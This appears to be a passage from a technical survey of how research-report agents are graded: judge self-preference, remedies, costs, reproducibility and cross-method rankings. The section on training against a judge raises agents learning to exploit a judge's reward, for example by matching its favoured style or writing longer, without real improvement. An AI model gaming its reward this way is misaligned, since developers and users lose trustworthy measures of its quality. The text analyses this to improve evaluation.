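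The researchers graded 59 entries from a competition in which systems wrote reports from news articles in several languages. They made one set of questions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another with Llama 3.3 70B, then compared the resulting rankings with one based on human-written questions. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.73 for Claude's questions and 0.32 for Llama's.

Ten entries had used Llama to draft questions and answers before writing their reports. These ten scored far too high when Llama also wrote the grading questions, probably because they had already drafted similar ones. Claude's questions didn't inflate their scores in this way. The Llama questions also came from documents, so grounding the criteria in sources didn't prevent the problem.

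This pattern comes from existing entries, not a controlled experiment. The ten entries shared a method as well as a model, and Llama may just write worse questions. Li and colleagues expect that the same method with Claude would score too high on Claude's questions, but they didn't test this. The two automatic rankings matched the ranking from human-written questions and human grading equally well overall (0.51), though Claude's was better at ordering the top systems.

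To test directly whether criteria favour the model that wrote them, researchers could run the same agent with two different models and grade both sets of reports using each model's criteria.

### Which remedies work?

**Mixed-family panels** have the best support. On code, the majority vote of five judges from different families reduced GPT-5's ratio from 20.15 to 4.18. Some of what remains is probably because all the judges find GPT-5's mistakes harder to spot. But the judges also tend to make the same errors, which a vote can't correct.

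Pombal and colleagues' regression doesn't support their claim that most of the benefit comes from including high-quality judges. It uses the average of the judges' individual ratios instead of the panel's ratio, and in it more accurate judges show higher self-preference.

The mix of model families on a panel also affects the results. Awuni and colleagues found that changing it altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced between families. Suppose each judge adds 8 points to the scores of agents from its own family. If a panel of four averages its scores, an agent gains 2 points when one judge shares its family, 4 when two do, and none when no judge does. Excluding judges from an agent's own family avoids this, but different agents then have different judges, so the scores need adjusting for how strict each judge is.

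An agent can do well even when no judge on the panel comes from its own model family. Kimi came first in *FinResearchBench II*, where the judges were GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

**Dropping disputed criteria** also reduced self-preference on IFEval. This method removes criteria on which judges disagree, such as when a judge passes its own report and the others fail it. It may also remove useful criteria, since a similar filter removed about three-quarters of the criteria in *FinResearchBench II*. Criteria about analysis are especially at risk because they are among the hardest to judge.

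**Rewriting outputs in one style** removes some of the clues that a judge responds to. When Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite two Llama models' answers in the same style, one model's self-preference fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points and the other's from 18.7 to 7.2. For research reports, this would only suit grading content, since rewriting changes the presentation. It could also introduce factual errors into a long report.

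Grounding criteria in documents limits how far a judge can rely on its own preferences, but *DoGMaTiQ* suggests that the model writing the criteria should also come from a different family than the agents. That is hard to arrange when a public benchmark tests agents from every major developer. Generating criteria with models from several families and reporting the scores separately would at least show whether the ranking depends on which model wrote the criteria.

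### Training an agent against a judge

When a judge's scores serve as a training reward, the agent has thousands of chances to learn what the judge scores highly. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make it easier for agents to exploit the reward without improving, but they leave this for future work.

DeepRubric is a useful example because it involves three model families. Its pipeline starts from a topic and builds a tree of smaller questions, with supporting documents for each. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses the tree to write both a research task and its criteria, and GPT-5.1 checks them. During training, Qwen3.5-35B grades reports from an agent based on Qwen3-8B, so the judge and the agent are related. The reward for a report is

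$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{citations}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

The Qwen judge determines the whole rubric score and 60% of the citation score, or 62% of the maximum reward.

A fixed bonus for Qwen's reports would not affect training. For each task, the agent writes eight reports, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge adds 0.05 to all eight, the average also rises by 0.05, so the same reports are reinforced. But a bonus that varies within the group is a problem. If the judge favours the reports whose style is most familiar to it, training will push the agent towards that style.

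Testing the agent with an unrelated judge is a partial safeguard. During this training, the agent's score on DeepResearch Bench, whose original judge is Gemini, rose from 38.0 to 43.6, so it seems to have learned more than how to score well with a Qwen judge. However, it could also have learned something that raises scores from many families of judges, such as writing longer reports, and only a blind comparison by people could rule that out.

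Changing the model that checked the criteria made little difference. After 75 training steps, the agent averaged 67.1 on three benchmarks with GPT-5.1 as the checker and 67.0 with DeepSeek. But when a model wrote criteria for the same tasks from ordinary search results instead of the tree, the average fell to 63.3.

Zhu and colleagues also planted three to five false facts in each of 750 reports and compared the scores of the true and false versions. With the same judge, the true version scored higher in 93.9% of pairs under the tree-based criteria and 86.8% under the search-based ones. False reports were therefore less likely to earn as much reward as true ones under the better-grounded criteria, even though the judge and the agent were still related.

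## What does each method cost?

People can write a rubric once and use it to grade any number of reports. Checking citations requires no criteria, but it means reading the cited pages again for every new report. The cost of building a benchmark and the cost of grading one more system therefore need separate estimates.

### Building the benchmark

Sharma et al. and Wang et al. report how many hours of human labour their benchmarks took. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* repeats the figure for DeepResearch Bench II.

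| Benchmark | Hours | Tasks | Hours per task | Main human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | Over 2,800 | 101 | About 28 | Writing and reviewing prompts and criteria |
| LiveResearchBench | Over 1,500 | 100 | About 15 | Writing queries, checking a model's checklists |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Over 400 | 132 | About 3 | Expert review of a model's criteria |

These totals cover different work, so the ninefold difference doesn't measure the teams' relative efficiency. The 400 hours seem to cover only the experts' review, not the annotators' earlier revisions. They certainly leave out the time other experts spent writing the 132 source articles. The difference is even larger per criterion, at about 65 minutes for ResearchRubrics and two and a half for DeepResearch Bench II. Two and a half minutes is enough to check a statement against an article, but not to work out what a good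 report should contain.

None of these sources gives a rate of pay, but at an assumed $50 an hour, the three benchmarks would have cost about $140,000, $75,000 and $20,000. Doctors and lawyers charge more. Professionals are also hard to recruit. *ProfBench* (2025), a set of 80 tasks with criteria from chemists, physicists, consultants and financiers, gives this as one reason such benchmarks are small.

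Model-written criteria are far cheaper. Huang and colleagues spent $1,611 on model calls to build their 144 tasks, or about $11 per task. Four-fifths of this went on choosing which Wikipedia links to follow. Writing all 44,102 criteria cost only $295, less than a cent each. The $1,611 covers only the 48 starting articles that the team kept out of 240 candidates. If the others cost as much each, the total was about $8,000, still a small fraction of what ResearchRubrics probably cost.

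### How many model calls does a report need?

A judge needs 25 calls to apply 25 criteria one at a time, and it reads the whole report in each call. Applying them all at once takes one call. Using two judges, as Wang and colleagues do, doubles the number of calls in either case.

RACE scores a report on all its criteria in a single call. It needs several more calls per task to set the weights and write the criteria, but these serve for every later report. (It may also need a call to strip the citations.)

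For a report with 100 claim–source pairs, FACT makes at least one call to list the pairs, fetches the pages and then makes 100 judgments. Leung and colleagues test relevance and support separately, which takes 200 calls.

| What the judge does | Calls per report |
|---|---|
| 25 criteria, all at once | 1 |
| 25 criteria, one at a time | 25 |
| 25 criteria, one at a time, two judges | 50 |
| 100 pairs, support only | A little over 100 |
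| 100 pairs, relevance and support separately | 200 |

Comparing every system with every other takes the most judgments. To grade nine systems on 40 tasks, Wu and colleagues used 6,984 ratings of single reports and 23,256 comparisons. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. These totals imply that 776 of the benchmark's criteria apply to single reports and 323 to pairs. A tenth system would add 776 ratings and 5,814 comparisons (323 criteria × nine existing systems × two orders). A twentieth would add 12,274 comparisons. RACE avoids this growth by comparing every report with the same reference.

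### Prices in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Du and colleagues found that RACE cost $0.04 per query with o4-mini as the judge, $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, $0.37 with o3 and $0.47 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude cost almost 12 times as much as o4-mini but agreed with the experts about as often (70.8% of pairs, compared with 70.9%).

The best recent figures for rubrics come from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit that makes a separate call for each criterion. They graded three agents' reports on the 65 questions of ResearcherBench, which have about 14 criteria each. Dividing their totals by 65 gives the cost per report:

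| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | $0.94 | $0.15 |
| OpenAI | $0.58 | $0.10 |
| Grok | $0.19 | $0.03 |

As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash was about six times cheaper than Sonnet for every agent, and it ranked the three agents in the same order. Report length affected the cost almost as much as the choice of judge did, with the Gemini agent's long reports costing five times as much to grade as Grok's. Averaged over the three agents, a verdict cost 4 cents with Sonnet and two-thirds of a cent with Flash, so grading a report against a 25-criterion rubric would cost about $1.00 with Sonnet or $0.17 with Flash.

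Short texts are much cheaper to grade than research reports. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which covers exam answers, essays, dialogues and other texts, 1,000 verdicts cost between $0.37 and $4.11, depending on which of three language models was used. At 4 cents each, 1,000 Sonnet verdicts on research reports would cost $40.

Huang and colleagues spent $0.27 per report on about 306 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, or less than a tenth of a cent each. At that price, the judge almost certainly applied many criteria in each call. But batching criteria made some judges less accurate in Peng and colleagues' tests.

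For citation checks, Leung and colleagues give only relative prices. The most expensive of their eight judges, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B and about 23 times as much as GPT-5-mini, but was not measurably better at judging whether a source supports a claim.

The dollar cost of a citation check can be roughly estimated using prices from *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests judges on long videos and lists each judge's token use and bill. Judging videos, like checking citations, probably involves much more reading than writing. If each cited page has 5,000 tokens, checking support for 100 pairs takes about 556,000 tokens, including the call to list the pairs.

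| Judge | Price per million tokens | 100 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.17 | $0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.40 | $0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.22 | $0.68 |

Testing relevance in a separate call would nearly double these costs. Leung and colleagues note that combining the two tests in one call, or caching the text so that the model doesn't process it at full price each time, would reduce them.

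### Evaluators that search for themselves

Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that DREAM is slower and more expensive than a judge without tools, but they give no price. They suggest caching results or using the full evaluation selectively.

The cost of writing a report is a reasonable stand-in for the cost of grading one with an evaluator like DREAM, which does similar research. Huang and colleagues paid between $0.01 and $2.13 per report for their 16 agents, with Claude Opus 5 at $1.81. Search fees can be small by comparison, and came to $0.12 per research task in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025). But DREAM checks 30 claims in each report and looks for evidence for and against them, so it may need far more searches than a simple agent. An estimate of $2 per report seems sensible, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

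### A budget for 100 tasks and ten systems

Suppose a team grades ten systems on 100 tasks every year, which makes 1,000 reports, and updates the benchmark once at the start of each later year. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- **Labour** costs $50 an hour. A human-written rubric takes 28 hours per task and has 25 criteria, which the judge applies one at a time.
- **A refresh** of the human rubrics means rechecking 40% of the criteria, at 15 minutes each. The 40% comes from *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark in which about that share of the expert-written criteria name specific figures, events or documents. For 2,500 criteria, this takes 250 hours.
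- **Reports** have 10,000 tokens and 100 claim–source pairs, and cited pages have 5,000 tokens.
- **The judge** costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the prices that *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project to collect AI evaluation results, uses for a mid-tier model. It writes 200 tokens per criterion and 100 per citation. Instructions add 500 tokens to each single-criterion call, 3,000 to a RACE call and 300 to each citation check. Listing the pairs takes 10,000 tokens of reading and 6,000 of writing.
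- **The closed loop** is RACE with 25 criteria. Each task gets new criteria at Huang and colleagues' price (about $0.17) and a new reference report for $2, and both are replaced at every refresh.
- **The searching evaluator** costs $2 per task to write criteria and $2 to check each report.

The budget leaves out writing the reports, fetching pages, and staff time to run the evaluation. It includes time for writing the questions only for the human rubrics, as part of their 28 hours, which makes the rubrics look somewhat more expensive than they are.

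These assumptions give the following costs per report:

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 human-written criteria, one at a time | 262,500 | 5,000 | $0.86 |
| RACE | 23,000 | 5,000 | $0.14 |
| Citation workflow | 540,000 | 16,000 | $1.86 |

The first figure is close to the $1.00 implied by Rao and Callison-Burch's bills, and the second is close to the $0.13 that Du and colleagues paid in 2025. Applying all the human-written criteria at once would cost $0.11.

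| Method | Build | Yearly refresh | Grade 1,000 reports | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written rubric | $140,000 | $12,500 | $860 | $140,860 | $13,360 |
| Closed loop (RACE) | $220 | $220 | $140 | $360 | $360 |
| Citation workflow | $0 | $0 | $1,860 | $1,860 | $1,860 |
| Evaluator with search | $200 | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 | $2,200 |

Labour accounts for over 99% of the human rubric's first-year cost, so a cheaper judge would hardly change the total. Switching the citation workflow's judge to Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, would lower its yearly bill from $1,860 to about $220.

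The closed loop's $360 understates its cost because it excludes checking whether the scores can be trusted. Du and colleagues' comparison of RACE with human scores took experts about 225 hours, or $11,250 at the same wage, which is about 30 times the method's yearly running cost. The other methods need validation too, but a team with human-written rubrics has already paid for people to decide what counts as a good report.

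### When does a human-written rubric pay off?

A human-written rubric never becomes cheaper than the closed loop under these assumptions, because it costs more both to write and to apply. But its labour cost per report falls as more reports share it. If *B* is the cost of building the rubrics and *R* the cost of each refresh, the labour cost per report after *k* years is

$$\frac{B + (k-1)R}{1000\,k}$$

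| Years in use | Never refreshed | 250-hour refresh each year | Rewritten each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140 | $140 | $140 |
| 3 | $47 | $55 | $140 |
| 5 | $28 | $38 | $140 |
| 10 | $14 | $25 | $140 |

With a 250-hour refresh, the cost stays at or above $12.50 per report however long the benchmark lasts. The team saves nothing if it has to rewrite the rubrics every year.

It is fairer to compare a rubric's cost with that of paying an expert to read each report. Du and colleagues' experts took 22 minutes per report, which costs about $18. A rubric that never changes becomes cheaper than expert reading after about 8,000 reports, or 80 systems. With the yearly refresh, a rubric used on ten systems a year would take 26 years to become cheaper, which is longer than any benchmark is likely to last. At 50 systems a year, it would become cheaper in the second year. The wage makes little difference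 to this comparison because both costs are mostly labour.

At ten systems a year, a rubric refresh that takes more than about 350 hours permanently eliminates the saving, because experts could read all 1,000 reports in roughly the same time. That is only an eighth of the time spent writing the rubrics. This comparison is too favourable to hand grading, because one expert's overall impression is less informative than 25 separate verdicts, and a careful reading takes longer than the 22 minutes assumed here.

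Having experts review rubrics drafted by a model costs $15,000 for 100 tasks, at three hours per task. Even with 71 criteria per task, the rubrics pay for themselves by the time ten systems have been graded. But the criteria contain answers that can go out of date, and rechecking 40% of the 7,100 criteria at 15 minutes each would take 710 hours, more than twice the 300 hours of the original review.

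Adding a cut-off date to each question would avoid most of this work, but the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent can find the latest facts.

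## Would the same report get the same score again?

The same report can get a different score when it is graded again. The LLM judge may give a different answer the second time, or its developer may withdraw the model. Criteria, cited web pages and reference reports can also change, though not every method depends on all three.

| What changes | Human-written rubric | Closed loop (RACE) | Citation workflow | Evaluator with search |
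|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's answers, at random | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The judge model | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The criteria | Only if people revise them | Exposed, unless developers store them | Not exposed | Exposed, unless developers store them |
| Web pages | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The reference report | Not exposed | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

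### The same judge, twice

In the *ViDR* paper, Shi, Jia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 grade a sample of reports three times each with the same instructions. It scored five qualities from 1 to 5, and the overall score was their average. For 99% of the reports, the three overall scores were within half a point of each other.

Half a point is a wide margin on this benchmark, where the four commercial agents had average scores between 2.55 and 2.82. The gap between the highest and lowest of a report's three overall scores is more informative, and it averaged 0.14. The least stable quality was verifiability, meaning how easily a reader can trace the main claims to evidence, with an average range of 0.26.

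*RubricAtlas* provides an estimate on a scale of 0 to 100. Its judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ran at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to make a model choose its most likely answer every time. When Wang and colleagues graded 100 of the reports again, the scores still changed. They took the standard deviation of the differences between the two runs, which must have been about 5.8 points, and divided it by √2 because both runs contain errors. Dividing again by √98 gives the error in an agent's average over 98 tasks:

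$$\frac{5.8}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 4.1 \qquad \frac{4.1}{\sqrt{98}} \approx 0.4$$

A report that scored 60 could therefore easily score 55 or 65 the next time, while an agent's average would hardly move.

The 0.4 figure depends on errors on different reports being independent, which seems not to be quite true. Scores averaged 1.8 points lower in the second run. Independent errors would typically move the average of 100 reports by about 0.6 points, so a drop of 1.8 is unlikely to be chance. The team had shortened the wording of some criteria between the runs, which is the most obvious explanation.

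Random variation in the judge accounts for little of the uncertainty in an agent's average score. The top agent in *RubricAtlas*, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59.5 with a margin of error of 4.3 points. Nearly all of that margin comes from the choice of tasks, and a judge with no random variation would only reduce it to about 4.2. Adding tasks therefore improves comparisons between agents more than grading each report several times. The margin leaves out how much an agent's reports would vary if it repeated the same task, since each agent wrote only one report per task.

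The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* warns that a judge can give different verdicts on unchanged text, so small leads still call for caution. For example, LongCat leads ChatGPT's agent on DeepResearch Bench by 0.30 points, or about a tenth of a point on the judge's ten-point scale.

Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit can save each of the judge's answers and reuse it when the model, prompt and settings are the same. This makes a published score reproducible, but it doesn't show whether the judge would give the same answers if it graded the report again.

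### A different judge

Wang and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-6-luna, grade all 989 reports. The two judges agreed on 85.4% of 81,469 verdicts (kappa 0.71), but GPT-6-luna's scores were 8.0 points lower on average. It marked 48% of criteria as met, compared with 56% for DeepSeek. These figures imply that about 11 in every 100 criteria were marked as met only by DeepSeek, and about three only by GPT-6-luna.

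The ranking of the ten agents was much more stable than their scores. DeepSeek put 36 pairs of agents more than one point apart, and GPT-6-luna reversed only one of them. It reversed none of the 28 pairs that were more than two points apart.

Comparing scores from different judges can be misleading. Claude came first under both judges, with 59.5 from DeepSeek and 50.6 from GPT-6-luna. Kimi-K3 came eighth under both, and DeepSeek gave it 50.5. Someone who compared Claude's GPT-6-luna score with Kimi-K3's DeepSeek score would conclude that they were about equally good.

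Rao and Callison-Burch's results on ResearcherBench look less reassuring. Their two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts (kappa 0.53). Scores are out of 100:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's agent | 69.2 | 81.0 |
| OpenAI's agent | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Grok's agent | 57.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemini's lead over OpenAI | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| p-value of that lead | 0.003 | 0.219 |

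The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two agents were equally good. Gemini's lead is statistically significant under Sonnet but not under Flash.

This is consistent with *RubricAtlas*. Both studies found that changing the judge changed the scores a lot but mostly preserved the order. Neither shows that judges can reliably separate agents with similar scores. In *RubricAtlas*, Claude's lead over the second-placed agent, GLM-5.3, was 2.0 points under one judge and 1.0 under the other, and neither lead was significant.

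The judges may not disagree about Gemini's lead at all, even though one p-value is below 0.05 and the other is above it. Calculated from the p-values, the plausible range for the lead is roughly 2 to 12 points under Sonnet and −2 to 10 under Flash, so the two ranges overlap heavily.

Flash's leniency explains most of the difference. Flash scored both Gemini and OpenAI as if it had passed about 39% of what Sonnet failed. Applying that rate to both agents shrinks the lead from 7.2 points under Sonnet to 4.4, close to the 3.9 under Flash.

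However, Flash raised OpenAI's scores by 15 points and Gemini's by 12, but Grok's by only 4. Grok's reports were by far the shortest, judging by what they cost to grade. Length also mattered in *RubricAtlas*, where DeepSeek's scores exceeded GPT-6-luna's by more for agents that wrote longer reports (a correlation of 0.82 across the ten agents). That effect was small, shifting no agent's score by more than about 1.4 points relative to the others. But a new judge could reverse the order of two agents with close scores if one writes much longer reports.

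The choice of judge matters especially when criteria are vague. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues had both judges apply ten general rules about flawed arguments, such as whether a report overstates a cause. The median kappa was only 0.16. For a rule about whether sources are qualified to support the claims, DeepSeek flagged 341 answers and GPT-6-luna flagged 25, with only eight in common. The judges ran with different amounts of reasoning on this task, so the vague wording may not be the only cause of the disagreement. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the judges disagreed on 28% of criteria about critical analysis but only 14–15% of those about listing items or covering them in depth.

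### When a judge retires

Developers can't always keep the same judge. In April 2026, Du and colleagues warned users of DeepResearch Bench that Google would deprecate Gemini 2.5 Pro, the benchmark's RACE judge, on June 17. They tested three possible replacements on the 200 reports that experts had scored. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 73.0% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 71.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had agreed on 71.3%, so any of the three would have been a reasonable choice.

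On May 11, Du and colleagues made GPT-5.5 the official RACE judge and GPT-5.4-mini the model for FACT, the benchmark's citation workflow. They put old and new results on separate leaderboards so that rankings "remain directly comparable within each evaluator". They don't suggest comparing scores across the two. From June, they planned to maintain only the new leaderboard. They would regrade the reports from the original paper, but other developers had to resubmit theirs.

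The reference reports and criteria stayed the same, so the regraded scores give a rough idea of what the new judge changed. The LongCat team reproduces the official leaderboard as it stood in September 2026, which can be set beside the scores that Du and colleagues published in 2025:

| Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 48.88 | 49.98 | +1.10 |
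| OpenAI | 46.98 | 47.84 | +0.86 |
| Perplexity | 42.25 | 43.05 | +0.80 |
| Grok | 40.24 | 41.22 | +0.98 |

The order is the same, and all four scores rose by about a point. Some of the rise may be due to new code for cleaning the reports, which Du and colleagues introduced at the same time. Google's lead over OpenAI grew slightly, from 1.90 to 2.14, even though the new judge is OpenAI's. This is mild evidence that the lead didn't come from a Gemini judge favouring Google's reports, although the new judge still used Gemini's criteria and references.

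Adding a point to old scores isn't precise enough to compare them with those near the top of the new leaderboard. The changes for these four agents differ by up to 0.3 points, while the top two entries are only 0.2 apart (55.99 and 55.78). None of the four scored above 50 either, so their results are little evidence of how the new judge scores stronger reports.

Benchmarks with human-written rubrics are just as vulnerable to losing their judge model. In September 2026, the LongCat team graded DeepResearch Bench with GPT-5.5 but still used Gemini 2.5 Pro for ResearchRubrics, following that benchmark's original setup. If Gemini 2.5 Pro becomes unavailable, the rubrics will still be usable, but nobody will be able to reproduce the scores. A judge with downloadable weights would avoid this problem because developers could keep running the same version.

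### New criteria

Du and colleagues store RACE's criteria as data files, so every agent is graded on the same ones. A closed loop that writes new criteria for every evaluation sets a slightly different test each time, which can change scores considerably. When another model rebuilt ten of *DRBench Pro*'s tasks, all four agents scored 12 to 18 points lower.

That experiment changed the tasks as well as the criteria. Wang and colleagues isolated the choice of criteria by keeping every report and verdict fixed and changing only which expert reports the criteria came from. For each type of research, they drew one, three or ten expert reports at random and kept only the analytical questions that at least one of them addressed. They repeated this 200 times and compared the results with the ranking from the full set of questions:

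| Expert reports per type | Average rank correlation (tau) | Same, for random questions | Draws with a different winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0% |

The third column shows results for the same number of questions picked at random, so part of the change comes from having fewer questions. With one expert report, though, the winner changed in 24% of draws, compared with 7% for random questions. Criteria based on a single source can therefore change who wins, but ten sources nearly settle the ranking. The experiment probably understates the effect of generating new criteria, because a model writing them would also change the wording.

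### Web pages that change

FACT fetches every cited page when it grades a report, so its result depends on the date. Suppose 24 of a report's 32 claim–source pairs pass, but the pages for four of those 24 disappear within a year. Citation accuracy then falls from 75% to 63% if the workflow counts the four pairs as failures, or to 71% if it excludes them. An edited page can also change a verdict in either direction. Saving the text of each page at the first grading would prevent this and let other researchers check the verdicts.

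Saved pages make it possible to regrade an old report, but not to compare two agents that searched the web on different dates. That comparison requires both agents to search the same pages, so DeepResearchGym replaces commercial search services with its own search engine over a fixed collection. It has separate indexes for two English-language collections, so researchers can choose between part of ClueWeb22, a curated set of pages from 2022, and a snapshot of FineWeb from late 2024, which is newer but noisier.

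*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) extends the system with about 197 million documents from a newer FineWeb snapshot and explains how its searches are made repeatable. A model turns each document into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. The search engine does the same for a query and returns the five closest documents it finds, in order of distance. Because the documents and search settings never change, the same query always gives the same list. The agent also runs only one tool at a time, because results from several tools running at once could arrive in a different order each time. But the agent's model may still word its queries differently on a second run, so a fixed collection removes only the variation that comes from searching.

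The main drawback of a fixed collection is that it lacks recent information. An agent limited to pages from 2024 can't discover that ByteDance signed a deal for TikTok's American business in December 2025, so the benchmark can't test whether it finds the latest facts. DeepResearchGym's collections also leave out sources in languages other than English. A fixed collection also doesn't test how an agent handles live-web problems such as dead links and pages that block automated visitors.

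The loss may be small for questions that don't depend on recent events. Bosse et al. (2025) built a frozen set of web pages for the 89 research tasks in a separate benchmark, also called Deep Research Bench. Agents did about as well with the frozen pages as on the live web. However, people had worked out the answers to those tasks in advance. A long report draws on far more sources, so missing pages could matter more.

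A shared collection also makes it easier to explain differences between agents. The *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* compares agents that all use the same search system on a fixed set of documents, so a better search engine can't explain why one agent scores higher than another.

### A reference report that ages

Keeping RACE's references from April 2025 helps repeatability. Google's agent from that period wrote both the references and one of the original sets of reports, so that set should score close to 50. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, it scores 49.98.

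But the references are now much weaker than the best reports. The leader's score of 55.99 means its reports get about 27% more points than the references (0.56/0.44 is about 1.27). Even if the judge gave the leader full marks, the references would average at most about 7.9 out of ten. The leaders are therefore probably close to the top of the judge's scale, where RACE has little room to show further improvement.

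New references would restore that room but change every score. A report that averages 8.0 scores 50 against an equally good reference, but 100 × 8/(8 + 9), or about 47, against a new one that averages 9.0. Developers would have to regrade every old report they wanted to keep on the leaderboard. Du and colleagues could do this for their original agents, because they have published the full text of those agents' reports.

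## Do the methods rank the same systems alike?

In 2025, two teams tested the deep research agents of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. Du and colleagues graded the reports with a closed-loop LLM judge (RACE) and a citation check (FACT), while Sharma and colleagues used human-written rubrics (ResearchRubrics).

| Agent | RACE | ResearchRubrics | FACT: citation accuracy | FACT: effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
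| Google | 48.9 | 67.7% | 81.4% | 111 |
| OpenAI | 47.0 | 66.4% | 78.0% | 41 |
| Perplexity | 42.3 | 56.6% | 90.2% | 31 |

RACE, the human-written rubrics and the number of effective citations all rank the systems in the same order. Perplexity is last in that order but first on citation accuracy.

Only the order of the systems can be compared across methods. Sharma and colleagues point out that no agent reached 70% on their rubrics or 50 on DeepResearch Bench, and they take this as a sign of fundamental limits in how the agents are built. But DeepResearch Bench's RACE scores are relative to a reference report, so a score just below 50 is weak evidence of how far an agent is from perfect. The citation figures in Sharma and colleagues' paper match Du and colleagues' results and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

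Du and colleagues also tested 12 ordinary models with search tools, which makes 16 systems with both a RACE and a FACT score. Across all 16, the Spearman rank correlation between RACE and citation accuracy is −0.29 (95% interval roughly −0.69 to 0.24), so there is no clear relationship. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most accurate citations (94%) and the lowest RACE score. This isn't surprising, because RACE removes citations before the judge reads the report. The correlation between RACE and the number of effective citations is 0.64, perhaps because thorough reports cite more, or because long reports do.

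DEER, which combines expert rubrics with claim checks, reverses the order of the top two systems. Han and colleagues gave OpenAI's agent 6.50 out of ten and Google's 6.42. OpenAI's agent scored higher on the soundness of its evidence (6.97 to 5.90), and Google's on the sufficiency of its evidence (7.61 to 6.89). The total is an unweighted average of seven dimensions. Counting sufficiency twice would put Google's agent ahead, 6.57 to 6.55, so the order depends on how the dimensions are weighted, which no experiment can settle.

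### Accurate reports that hardly cite anything

Ben Avraham and colleagues used DREAM to grade three open-source agents on queries from three benchmarks. All scores are out of 100.

| Agent | Factuality | Citation integrity | Reasoning quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 4.8 | 69.2 |
| Tongyi | 55.1 | 1.0 | 45.5 |
| LangChain, using GPT-5 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 57.3 |

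The agent with the worst factuality had the best citation integrity. DREAM calculates citation integrity from $A$, the share of checkable claims that have a citation, and $F$, how well the cited pages support them:

$$\text{CI} = \frac{2AF}{A + F}$$

A low value of either pulls the score down. Smolagents' 4.8 implies that it cited a source for only about 2.5% of its claims, unless nearly all its citations were bad. FACT ignores uncited claims, so it could give such an agent a high citation accuracy, and the problem would show only in the low number of effective citations.

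LangChain's agent cited much more, but its sources often didn't support its claims. A summary of the revised version of Du and colleagues' paper shows the same weakness. It lists LangChain's agent slightly ahead of Google's on RACE (50.6 to 49.7) but far behind on citation accuracy (33% to 78%), so a buyer who looked only at RACE would choose the agent with less accurate citations.

### The newest comparison

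The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* has the most direct recent comparison. In September 2026, a team at the Chinese company Meituan compared its own agent, LongCat, with three commercial products on three public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Source of the criteria | Judge | LongCat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | A model | GPT-5.5 | 55.25 | 54.95 | 53.43 | 50.21 |
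| DeepResearch Bench II | Expert articles, via a model and reviewers | GPT-5.5 | 51.35 | 47.16 | 48.18 | 46.72 |
| ResearchRubrics | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.83 | 74.21 | 72.91 | 64.92 |

LongCat came first and Gemini last on all three. ChatGPT and Claude swapped places on DeepResearch Bench II.

LongCat's developer ran the tests, so its first place deserves some caution. The team had used questions from DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics while developing the system, which probably helped it on those benchmarks. The number of graded reports also varied between products. Claude's ResearchRubrics score came from an outside source, and the team had no task-by-task grades to check it against. On the team's in-house benchmark, however, ChatGPT beat LongCat, 76.59 to 76.04.

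*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives separate scores for each quality of a report. LongCat ranked first for analysis or synthesis on all four benchmarks, and ChatGPT ranked first for presentation on all four. But Claude ranked second for presentation on RACE and the in-house benchmark, and last on the other two.

The team didn't report FACT scores, so this comparison doesn't include a citation check. The closest substitute is the ResearchRubrics criteria on references, where Claude scored 67, LongCat 65, ChatGPT 64 and Gemini 33. The benchmark has only about 90 such criteria, so the order of the top three means little.

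The team also reproduces the official leaderboards for DeepResearch Bench and its successor, which both use GPT-5.5 as the judge. ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch led the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in mid-September. LongCat's own score would have placed it third, but it isn't an official entry.

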